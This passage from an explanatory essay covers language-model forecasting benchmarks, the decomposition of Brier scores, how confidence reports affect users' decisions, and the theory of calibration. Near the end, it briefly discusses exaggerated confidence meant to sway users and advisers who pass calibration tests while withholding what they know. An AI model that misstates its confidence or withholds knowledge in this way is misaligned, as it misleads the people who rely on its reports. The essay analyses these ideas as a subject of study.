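| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.08 |

All four Claude models did better than the constant, and with more than 1,000 questions each, this is unlikely to be chance. The margin is small compared with that of Reporter B in the opening example, who had a skill score of 0.29. The constant has a slight advantage because it uses the share of "yes" outcomes, which nobody knew in advance. The larger Qwen model was clearly better than the smaller one, but the newer Claude models were no better than their predecessors, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions. These models had no access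 to news and relied on what they had learned in training, so the scores don't show how well a system with search would do.

Li and colleagues give Murphy's three terms for only one model, which they call "Opus". Its score on recent events is close to Opus 4.6's.

| | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
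| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus had a better Brier score on recent events than on older ones, many of which its training data may have covered, but its resolution was lower on the recent events. The Brier score improved because calibration error fell and because the outcomes were more lopsided, which lowered the uncertainty term. Its skill relative to the base rate was about 0.1 in both periods.

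The Claude models' errors were also more similar on recent events. The average correlation between their squared errors was 0.75, up from 0.53 on older events. Li and colleagues think the models all shifted their forecasts toward the base rate when they lacked information about the outcome. Testing whether the models represented sharper probabilities than they reported would require probing their internal signals.

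### Lopsided categories

The Brier scores also differed by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports, and Li and colleagues conclude that a question's category matters far more than which leading model answers it. But they don't report base rates or Murphy's terms by category, so some of these differences may come from the uncertainty term. For example, if only 15% of the weather questions had resolved "yes", forecasting 15% for every one would have scored about 0.128.

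Comparing models within a category avoids this problem because the models answered nearly the same questions. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.210 on the 115 weather questions, so Sonnet 4.5 did forecast them better. Comparisons in small categories are less informative. On geopolitics, which had only 34 questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, and tests five models on 300 of them. The paper gives base rates by category. For each category, the table compares Claude Opus 4.5 with a constant forecast equal to that category's base rate.

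| Category | Questions | Resolved "yes" | Constant's Brier score | Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 24 | 20.8% | 0.165 | 0.172 |
| Entertainment | 47 | 36.2% | 0.231 | 0.187 |
| Sports | 83 | 34.9% | 0.227 | 0.193 |
| Crypto | 11 | 27.3% | 0.198 | 0.240 |

The model did slightly worse than the constant forecast on elections, even though elections had the lowest Brier score of any category with more than three questions and Nel lists them among the subjects on which models do well. It beat the constant forecast on entertainment and sports, where its Brier scores were higher.

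### KalshiBench's skill scores

Across all 300 questions, only Claude Opus 4.5 had a positive skill score, and Nel concludes that the other four models did worse than a constant forecast. This conclusion is doubtful because Nel seems to have misread many of these models' probabilities. The prompt asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" and then to give its confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that answers "no" should give a number below 50%.

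| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Skill score | "No" answers | Probabilities below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.057 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | −0.407 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | −0.437 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | −0.446 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 0.395 | −0.799 | 231 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%, so it was probably stating its confidence in its own answer. If so, a correct "no" with 95% confidence was scored as a 95% forecast of "yes", for a penalty of 0.9025 instead of 0.0025. Two of the paper's tables support this reading. One lists GPT-5.2's accuracy as 33.7% when its confidence was 90% or more, although the other lists its error rate above 90% confidence as only 27.7%. Both figures can be correct if the first is the share of events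 that happened.

The other three models with negative scores have the same mismatch to a lesser degree. GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 65%, but the paper doesn't establish that it did worse than the base rate.

The problem hardly affects Claude Opus 4.5, and its published results are detailed enough to calculate Murphy's terms. Its calibration error was about 0.020, its resolution 0.034 and the uncertainty term 0.241, which gives the reported Brier score of 0.227. Miscalibration therefore cost the model more than half of what it gained from telling the questions apart. Perfect recalibration would have raised its skill score from 0.06 to at most 0.14. (With 300 forecasts in ten groups, sampling noise probably accounts for about 0.006 of both terms.)

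Nel also compares these results with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and gives their typical Brier scores as 0.15 to 0.20 and their ECE as 0.03 to 0.05. These figures can't serve as a human baseline for KalshiBench because Nel did not have anyone forecast its 300 questions. Nel attributes the Brier scores to a 2015 book and gives no separate source for the ECE.

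### Outcomes in the training data

A model tested on past events may remember an outcome instead of forecasting it. This would mostly inflate resolution, because the model could give probabilities near 0 or 1 and be right. Memory could explain why Opus had higher resolution on older Polymarket questions. It could also explain why, in the same data, the four Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded questions as on lightly traded ones when the events were older, but did worse on the heavily traded ones when the events were recent. Heavily traded questions probably concern prominent events, which training data is more likely to cover.

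Li and colleagues tried to keep their recent questions free of outcomes found in training data, but they used the same starting date, June 30, 2025, for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026, and about 480 of its 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions resolved before then. If this helped the model, the effect was small, since it scored no better than Sonnet 4.5. KalshiBench may have a similar overlap, because its questions closed after October 1, 2025, and the paper lists October 2025 as the cutoff for both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

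Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not a reliable fix. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models given such instructions did not forecast as if they were truly ignorant of the outcomes. The safest approach is to record forecasts before the events happen.

### Better calibrated than the market, but no more accurate

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested language models' forecasts with Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects forecasts on open Kalshi questions. The results cover 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports, that resolved before October 11, 2025. Each event contains one or more yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that could win a championship. Every model received the same news summaries and the current market prices.

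| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Average return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |

All five models had a lower ECE than the market price, but only GPT-5 had a lower Brier score, and its lead of 0.003 is within the margin of error. Because the questions are the same, the uncertainty term is too, so a model with a smaller calibration error than the market and a similar or worse Brier score must have lower resolution. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's probabilities matched observed frequencies more closely than the price did, but the price better separated events that happened from events that didn't.

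GPT-5 and the market may have almost the same resolution. If the gap between forecast and frequency were the same size in every group, the calibration term of the Brier score would be the square of the ECE, or about 0.005 for the market and 0.002 for GPT-5. That difference would account for GPT-5's entire lead. This is an inference, since the table of main results gives no resolution term. It is also approximate, because the Brier score weights every event equally, while the ECE appears to pool all the markets.

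A model could also get a lower ECE than the market just by recalibrating the market price it was shown, which would add no resolution. In a smaller test on 100 events, Yang and colleagues found that models did best with both news and market data and worst with neither, so much of the models' accuracy in the main results may come from the price.

The returns come from betting $1 in each market on whichever contract, "yes" or "no", looks cheaper relative to the model's forecast. A return below $1 is a loss, so even GPT-5 lost about 6 cents per dollar. Good calibration alone doesn't make money, because a profit requires forecasts that differ from the market price and are right often enough.

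Some of the models did better than the market when the event was far off. Prices incorporated news faster as the event approached, and in the last hours before resolution the market was more accurate than the models. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded forecasts from the final three hours.

### The edge over a market price

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, propose scoring a forecaster by how much lower its Brier score is than the market's on the same questions. They call this difference the Alpha Score. Write $C$ for calibration error, $R$ for resolution and $U$ for uncertainty, with subscripts $a$ for the AI agent and $m$ for the market. Then

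$$\text{edge} = (C_m - R_m + U) - (C_a - R_a + U) = (R_a - R_m) + (C_m - C_a)$$

The uncertainty term cancels. If the market is nearly calibrated, $C_m$ is close to zero, and

$$\text{edge} \approx R_a - R_m - C_a$$

So an agent can beat a calibrated price only by having higher resolution, and it loses whatever its own miscalibration costs.

Take 100 questions priced at 60 cents, of which 60 resolve "yes". The market is calibrated and scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An agent says 80% for half of them and 40% for the rest, and the events happen 70% and 50% of the time. The agent has found a real difference that the price does not reflect, and its resolution is higher by 0.1², or 0.01. But each of its forecasts is also off by ten percentage points, which costs another 0.01, so its edge is zero. After recalibration it would say 70% and 50%, and its edge would be 0.01. (This example is arithmetic, not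 an experiment.)

The edge can also understate how useful a forecast is to someone who has the price. An agent with one piece of information that the price doesn't reflect, and little else, would have lower resolution than the price and a negative edge, but combining its forecast with the price could still help. The forecast adds information if, among questions with the same price, events happen more often when the agent gives them a higher probability. In that case, the price has grouping loss that the agent's forecast can reduce.

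Prophet Arena suggests that the assumption of a calibrated market does not always hold. The market's ECE of 0.069 implies a mean squared calibration error of at least 0.0048, and an agent could gain that much by correcting miscalibrated prices, without knowing more than the market about any event. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect real edges to be only about 0.01 to 0.03, so these corrections could account for a substantial part of an agent's edge.

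Edges this small take a long time to measure. With price $b$, forecast $p$ and outcome $x$, the edge on one question is

$$(b-x)^2 - (p-x)^2$$

If the price is 0.60 and the forecast is 0.75, the agent gains 0.0975 when the event happens and loses 0.2025 when it doesn't. If the event has probability $q$, the variance of this gain or loss is $4q(1-q)(b-p)^2$. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that forecasts differ from the price by 0.15 and that the events are independent and equally likely to happen or not. Detecting an edge with 80% probability then takes about $0.139/\text{edge}^2$ questions, or roughly 350 for an edge of 0.02 and 1,400 for an edge of 0.01. An edge of 0.02 would be exceptional for such an agent, because even if its forecasts were exactly the true probabilities, its edge would be only 0.15², or 0.0225.

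These results are derived mathematically, but the paper's leaderboard comes from a simulation, even though the introduction describes a live evaluation. The simulated agents are named after real models, but their scores don't measure those models' performance. The most successful agent had a resolution of 0.065, compared with the market's 0.058, a slightly larger calibration error than the market, and an edge of 0.005. The simulation gave this agent a real advantage, but about 350 forecasts were too few to distinguish its edge from luck.

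### Standings in late 2026

The models in these tests are no longer the strongest, and specialized forecasting systems have improved quickly. ForecastBench, a benchmark that continually adds new questions, is one place to see the change. According to 2024 figures quoted by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, superforecasters scored 0.096 on it, the general public 0.121, and the best language model 0.122 even when it could see the crowd's forecast. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, found that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters there, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) adds that parity here means the two groups are statistically indistinguishable. (Its author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.)

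The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with its professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points. The near tie applies only to the best bots, since the professionals beat a team of all 274 bots by 12.08 points. Individual professionals also still took the top four places.

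In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and bots, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future had warned in August that doing well in a tournament is more like winning an exhibition match than passing a stringent test.

General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. This roughly fits Metaculus's (2026) estimate from February that major models given a standard prompt could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, may be harder for AI. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these.

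The evidence that AI forecasters beat market prices is weaker. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But people hear about traders like these because they won, and profits also depend on timing and bet size. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a 57-day trial in which six leading models traded with real money, and all six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi.

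These comparisons give each side a single overall score, so they can't show whether the remaining gap to the best human forecasters is in calibration or resolution. Telling the Future describes weaknesses in both. AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, which hurts calibration. They also miss connections that other forecasters make and fail to read some web pages, which probably lowers their resolution.

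It is also unclear how much more resolution anyone could achieve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets' errors on film revenues and sports were only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, thinks much of the remaining error may be unavoidable. The essay points out that sports leagues deliberately keep their contests hard to predict, so a small gain in sports can reflect a lot of skill. It gives AI forecasters about a 70% chance of eventually far surpassing the best humans.

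## What a person gains from a confidence report

A confidence report on a model's answer is useful only to the extent that it improves the user's decisions over the ones she would make without it. Economists call this improvement the value of information. It depends on the consequences of her decisions and on what she already knows, and calibration scores account for neither.

### The same reports at different stakes

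Reporters A, B and C from the opening example state their confidence in the same 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. Suppose that a user can accept an answer as it is or pay 1 to check it, which finds and fixes any error. An unchecked error costs her 4. Accepting an answer with a chance $p$ of being right costs her $4(1-p)$ on average, so checking is cheaper when

$$4(1-p) > 1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 0.75$$

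If she knows only that 70% of the answers are right, she checks everything at a cost of 1,000, because accepting everything would cost 300 × 4 = 1,200. Reporter A's constant 0.7 adds nothing to what she knows, so she still checks everything. With B, she accepts the 600 answers marked 0.9, of which 60 are wrong, and checks the 400 marked 0.4. Her cost falls to 60 × 4 + 400 = 640. C marks the same two groups 1.0 and 0.6, so she makes the same decisions at the same cost. C's exaggeration does no harm here because each of its numbers is on the same side of 0.75 as the true frequency.

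Suppose instead that an unchecked error costs 20, which raises the threshold to 0.95. Even B's better group is below that, so she checks everything at a total cost of 1,000, as she would have done without the report. If she takes C literally, she accepts the 600 answers marked 1.0, and the 60 errors among them cost 1,200. Checking the other 400 answers adds 400, for a total cost of 1,600.

| Cost of an error | Check below | No report | A | B | C, taken literally | C, recalibrated |
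|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 600 | 600 | 520 | 600 | 520 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 |

So a report can be calibrated and informative and still be useless to a particular user if it doesn't move any answers across her threshold. B moves answers across it only when an error costs between about 1.7 and 10. It saves the most, 400, when the threshold equals the base rate, because she would otherwise have no reason to prefer checking everything to accepting everything. Users with high stakes need confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones much better than B's does. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with a well-calibrated signal has to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

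Calibration protects a user who takes the numbers literally. If 90% of the answers marked 0.9 are right, the action that looks cheaper at 0.9 is cheaper for that group. Without the report, she would have to take the same action for every group, which can't cost less. So a calibrated report never leaves her worse off on average, whereas C's report cost her 600.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) divides the avoidable cost of a decision in a similar way. One part comes from miscalibration, and recalibration removes it. When an error costs 20, this part is the 600 that C adds. The other part comes from grouping loss, which recalibration can't remove. Someone who could spot every wrong answer would check only those 300, at a cost of 300, so up to 700 of the 1,000 that B's user incurs at these stakes may come from grouping loss.

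### A score that averages over stakes

A developer seldom knows what an error will cost each user. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, deal with this by averaging over users with different thresholds. In their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), a user with threshold $t$ accepts an answer if its stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$, and otherwise does without it. An accepted right answer is worth 1, an accepted wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$, and doing without is worth 0. The penalty is 1 for a user with a threshold of 0.5 and 19 for one with a threshold of 0.95. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally common, an answer's average value is

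$$\int_0^s 1\,dt = s \ \text{ if right}, \qquad -\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s) \ \text{ if wrong}$$

Under BAS, a right answer given at a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9, and a wrong one scores −1.40. At 0.99, a wrong answer scores −3.62. Confidences must be below 1, because a single error at exactly 1 would make the score infinitely negative. Like the Brier score, BAS is strictly proper.

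BAS is closely related to the RLCR training reward. If each user's gains and losses are weighted by $2(1-t)$, the same integrals give $1-(1-s)^2$ for a right answer and $-s^2$ for a wrong one, which is exactly RLCR's reward. BAS gives more weight than RLCR does to the users for whom an error does the most harm.

Wu and colleagues computed decision value for twelve models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all older than today's leading systems. Two of the models had nearly the same ECE on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but very different decision values.

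| Model | ECE | AURC | BAS | BAS after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 0.75 | −2.97 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Medium | 68.8% | 0.74 | −1.26 | not reported |

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, measures how well confidence ranks answers, and lower is better. It doesn't distinguish the two models either. The difference is that more of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence close to 1, which hardly changes an average gap but seriously harms users who set high thresholds.

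All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so users who took the models' confidence literally would on average have done better to ignore the answers. The larger models scored above zero on medical exam questions. Asking Llama for three candidate answers, each with a probability, raised its SimpleQA score to −0.25. Isotonic recalibration raised it to 0.02, which made the confidence harmless but not noticeably useful. A model that was right 20% of the time and always said 20% would score the same.

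A positive BAS doesn't show that the confidence reports are useful either. Reporter A scores 0.34 because its answers are right 70% of the time, which makes them worth having for many users. Anyone who already knows that rate gains nothing from A's confidence reports. Reporter B scores 0.44, and only the extra 0.10 comes from its confidence reports.

### What users think the model knows

BAS assumes that the user sees a number and acts on it, but people who use chatbots mostly see prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's internal confidence its prose conveys to readers. In the study, 301 people read models' answers and explanations to 40 questions each and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional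 subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old.

With ordinary explanations, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence, taken from token probabilities, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, probably partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of these questions, less often than many users would expect from experience.

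In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Participants trusted surer wording and longer explanations more, but length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of certainty. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

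However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also gave their own answers, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Their accuracy did not rise because they could tell which of the model's answers to doubt but did not know better ones. If they had been able to pay for a check, as in the example above, knowing which answers to doubt would probably have helped them.

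### Users with information of their own

An expert may gain little from a report because she already knows what it tells her. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of an AI's information as the value of the AI's and the person's information together, minus the value of the person's alone. For an expert, this can be close to zero even if the AI is accurate, and it stays there if the AI improves only at things she already knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that people improved more with AI models that had more of the information they themselves lacked.

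Even when an AI's confidence gives a person new information, she can find it hard to combine with what she already knows. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that perfectly calibrated confidence can prevent a sensible user from making the best decisions. A sensible user here is one who never becomes less willing to accept an answer because the AI's confidence, or her own, is higher. The invented numbers below show how this can happen. An unchecked error again costs 4, so the threshold is 0.75.

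| AI's confidence | User's own view | Answers | Share right | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Doubtful | 200 | 80% | Accept |
| 0.7 | Confident | 100 | 50% | Check |
| 0.9 | Doubtful | 100 | 70% | Check |
| 0.9 | Confident | 200 | 100% | Accept |

The AI is calibrated, since 210 of the 300 answers at 0.7 are right and 270 of the 300 at 0.9. The user's judgment is also somewhat informative, because the answers she doubts are correct slightly less often than the others (77% against 83%). But when she doubts an answer, she should accept it if the AI is *less* sure and check it if the AI is more sure. Her total loss would then be 360. A sensible user is unlikely to discover this rule, and the best she can do without it is to accept only when both she and the AI are confident, for a loss of 400. Going by the AI alone would give a loss of 420, and accepting everything 480.

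The AI's confidence is calibrated on average over the user's opinions but not within each of them. The proposed remedy is to recalibrate it separately for each level of her confidence, a form of multicalibration. The AI would then report 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 in the four rows. To do this, the AI has to ask for her opinion before giving its own.

The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, therefore ran an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the color of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. Three groups of about 100 people each had the same AI, which was perfectly calibrated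 by design, but saw different selections of cards. In the least aligned group, when a pile had more red than the AI's confidence implied, the cards shown tended to include too little red. For the other piles, they tended to include too much. The participants' impressions therefore misled them about the information missing from the AI's confidence.

When participants' first guess was not the likelier color, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the likelier color at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. Calibration scores did not reflect this, since the least aligned group had the lowest measured ECE, 0.036, against 0.055 and 0.090 for the other two. But the cards were also more misleading in some groups than in others, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference in final choices to alignment. The theoretical obstacle was small, because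 the best sensible rule did almost as well as the best rule of any kind.

A fourth group provides a cleaner comparison. Its cards were chosen the same way as the least aligned group's, but the AI's confidence was recalibrated for each level of participants' own confidence, using data from 302 other people. Recalibration may work, but it made little difference here. Final guesses improved by about two percentage points, and the evidence was strong only for rounds where the first guess was already the better one.

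### Deliberately overconfident advice

Some users trust good advice too little, and exaggerating its confidence can help them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. Participants answered 32 questions with two possible answers each on a sliding scale, then saw the advice and could revise their answers. The "AI" advice was the average response of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

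They first collected nearly 8,000 responses and trained a model to predict how people react to advice. People changed their response only about half the time. They then used this model to choose a transformation of the advice. With $A$ as the log-odds of the original advice, participants saw

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{sign}(A)(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

A positive $\beta$ sets a minimum confidence. With $\beta = 1$, for example, the advice never shows less than 73% for the answer it rates more likely. The transformation never changes which answer is rated more likely.

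Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people per task and randomly gave each person either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while participants in the first round of data collection scored 64% alone and 76% after seeing it. Adopting the advice every time would have helped them more than any change to its stated confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, which understated its accuracy on paintings. They acknowledge that exaggerated advice can mislead users and say that their method isn't suitable for practical use. They did not test experts or people who use the same advice long enough to adapt to it.

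*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which 150 people saw forecasts of rain and 175 saw forecasts of whether borrowers would repay their loans. Participants rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan. Recalibration with isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but neither people's trust nor the correlation between forecasts and decisions changed noticeably. This isn't very surprising, because isotonic regression almost preserves the order of the forecasts, the original errors were modest, and only 30 or 35 people saw each version.

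What did raise the correlation was a correction for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat a stated probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, the value that Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79%. They therefore applied an approximate inverse of this curve, which turns a calibrated 79% into 90% or slightly more. The correction raises high probabilities and lowers low ones, so it deliberately miscalibrates the forecasts. People followed the corrected forecasts more closely in both tasks. But Nizri and colleagues don't report whether those decisions were better, and a person can lose money by following a forecast more closely.

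Three other studies also find that displayed confidence has modest effects. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays of a language model's uncertainty at several levels of detail. Participants who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens agreed with the model more, although they were no more confident in its responses. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it was not.

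### Learning to read a miscalibrated report

A user who sees enough outcomes can recalibrate a report in her head. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested how well people do this. Each of 200 participants judged 50 times whether an AI was right about which color of dot was most common in a brief animation. The colors were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. Participants learned after each judgment whether it was correct. The AI was right half the time. In the standard version, its confidence was typically about 73% when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. Even this version was not calibrated, since nearly all the answers marked 70% were right. Other participants saw confidence that was shifted up, shifted down or reversed. In the reversed version, high confidence meant a probable error.

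| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with overconfident and underconfident reports as with the standard ones. Only reversed confidence remained a serious obstacle, and 44% of the participants who saw it never learned to use it. Li and Steyvers suggest that designers might tolerate more miscalibration if people can learn to correct it.

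But the experiment made learning unusually easy. Feedback was immediate, and the AI's confidence was so informative that an ideal observer could have correctly judged whether the AI was right in 97% of cases. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice may wait months to learn whether an answer was right, or never find out. In the early trials, which are a better guide to that situation, participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers.

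### The case for requiring calibration

The protection described above is a theorem for users who act on a report alone. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that predictions are calibrated if and only if no such user has swap regret, whatever her decision. Swap regret is the amount she could have saved by responding differently to some of the reported values. C's user has a swap regret of 80 when an error costs 2 and 600 when it costs 20, while A's and B's users have none at any cost. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) measures calibration error by the largest swap regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. This measure is a better guide to possible harm than ECE, but it is also zero for a base-rate reporter.

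A user can therefore act on calibrated predictions as if they were the best possible ones, as *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) points out, even though calibration is a much weaker property. This helps a developer whose users have very different stakes. Exaggerated confidence that helps a hesitant user can harm one who takes it literally. If B displayed 0.96 instead of 0.9, the user who loses 20 per error would accept those 600 answers and lose 1,600, as she would with C. Exaggeration may also stop working once people learn to discount it, which took Li and Steyvers's participants fewer than 50 trials. It is also hard to distinguish from a report designed to sway the user for the developer's benefit.

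Recalibration, by contrast, loses little because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, or nearly the same. A developer with graded answers can do it once, so that users don't each have to work out the correction from their own mistakes. The protection holds only on average, and only while new questions resemble the ones used for recalibration. It also doesn't protect users who combine the report with their own knowledge. To protect them, the developer would have to calibrate the reported confidence within each level of the user's own confidence, as in the card game, and few developers have the data for that.

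## Experts who pass calibration tests through ignorance or by withholding

When users insist on calibration, an adviser has a reason to pass calibration tests. She can pass while knowing nothing about the subject, or while knowing the answer to every question and withholding most of that knowledge. Statisticians and economists have studied both possibilities since the 1980s, usually with an imaginary weather forecaster, but their proofs apply to any source of probabilities, including a language model.

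### Weather chosen to defeat a fixed rule

If the climate is steady, ignorance is no obstacle. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, describes a forecaster who assumes only that every day has the same unknown chance of rain. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, her forecast for the next day is

$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}$$

If the share of rainy days settles at some value, her forecasts settle at the same value, and she is calibrated. She is a base-rate reporter who learns the base rate as she goes. But the share can swing back and forth forever if each wet or dry spell is much longer than the one before.

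Dawid wanted to know whether any method would be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. He had proved that a coherent forecaster, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them on what she sees, must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. He considered this a serious problem for the theory of coherence, because no record of failure could change her mind. A method calibrated on every sequence would have justified her certainty.

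Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, shows that no forecasting method is calibrated whatever the weather does. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, anyone who knows the rule and the past weather can work out her next forecast. An opponent, the "rainmaker", could do this and then choose the weather to make her miscalibrated. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, gives the simplest strategy, which is to make it rain (in his example, snow) exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The observed frequency of rain is then 100% on days with forecasts below 50% and zero on all other days. Each forecast therefore misses the observed frequency by at least 50 percentage points, so the forecaster's ECE never falls below 0.5.

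Oakes's own rainmaker sets the chance of rain as a function of the forecast, chosen so that the two are never equal. Such a function has to jump somewhere, because a continuous one would equal the forecast at some point, and the forecaster could safely announce that number every day. In Belot's version the jump is at 50%, where the chance of rain drops from 1 to 0. The forecaster can escape this by making it impossible to predict which side of the jump her forecast will fall on.

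### Foster and Vohra's theorem

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that if the forecaster can randomise, she can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever weather the rainmaker chooses. Each day she draws her forecast at random, with probabilities that depend on the past. The rainmaker may know those probabilities and the whole history, but must choose the weather without seeing the draw. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that it "cannot be true", and that it appeared seven years after the technical report.

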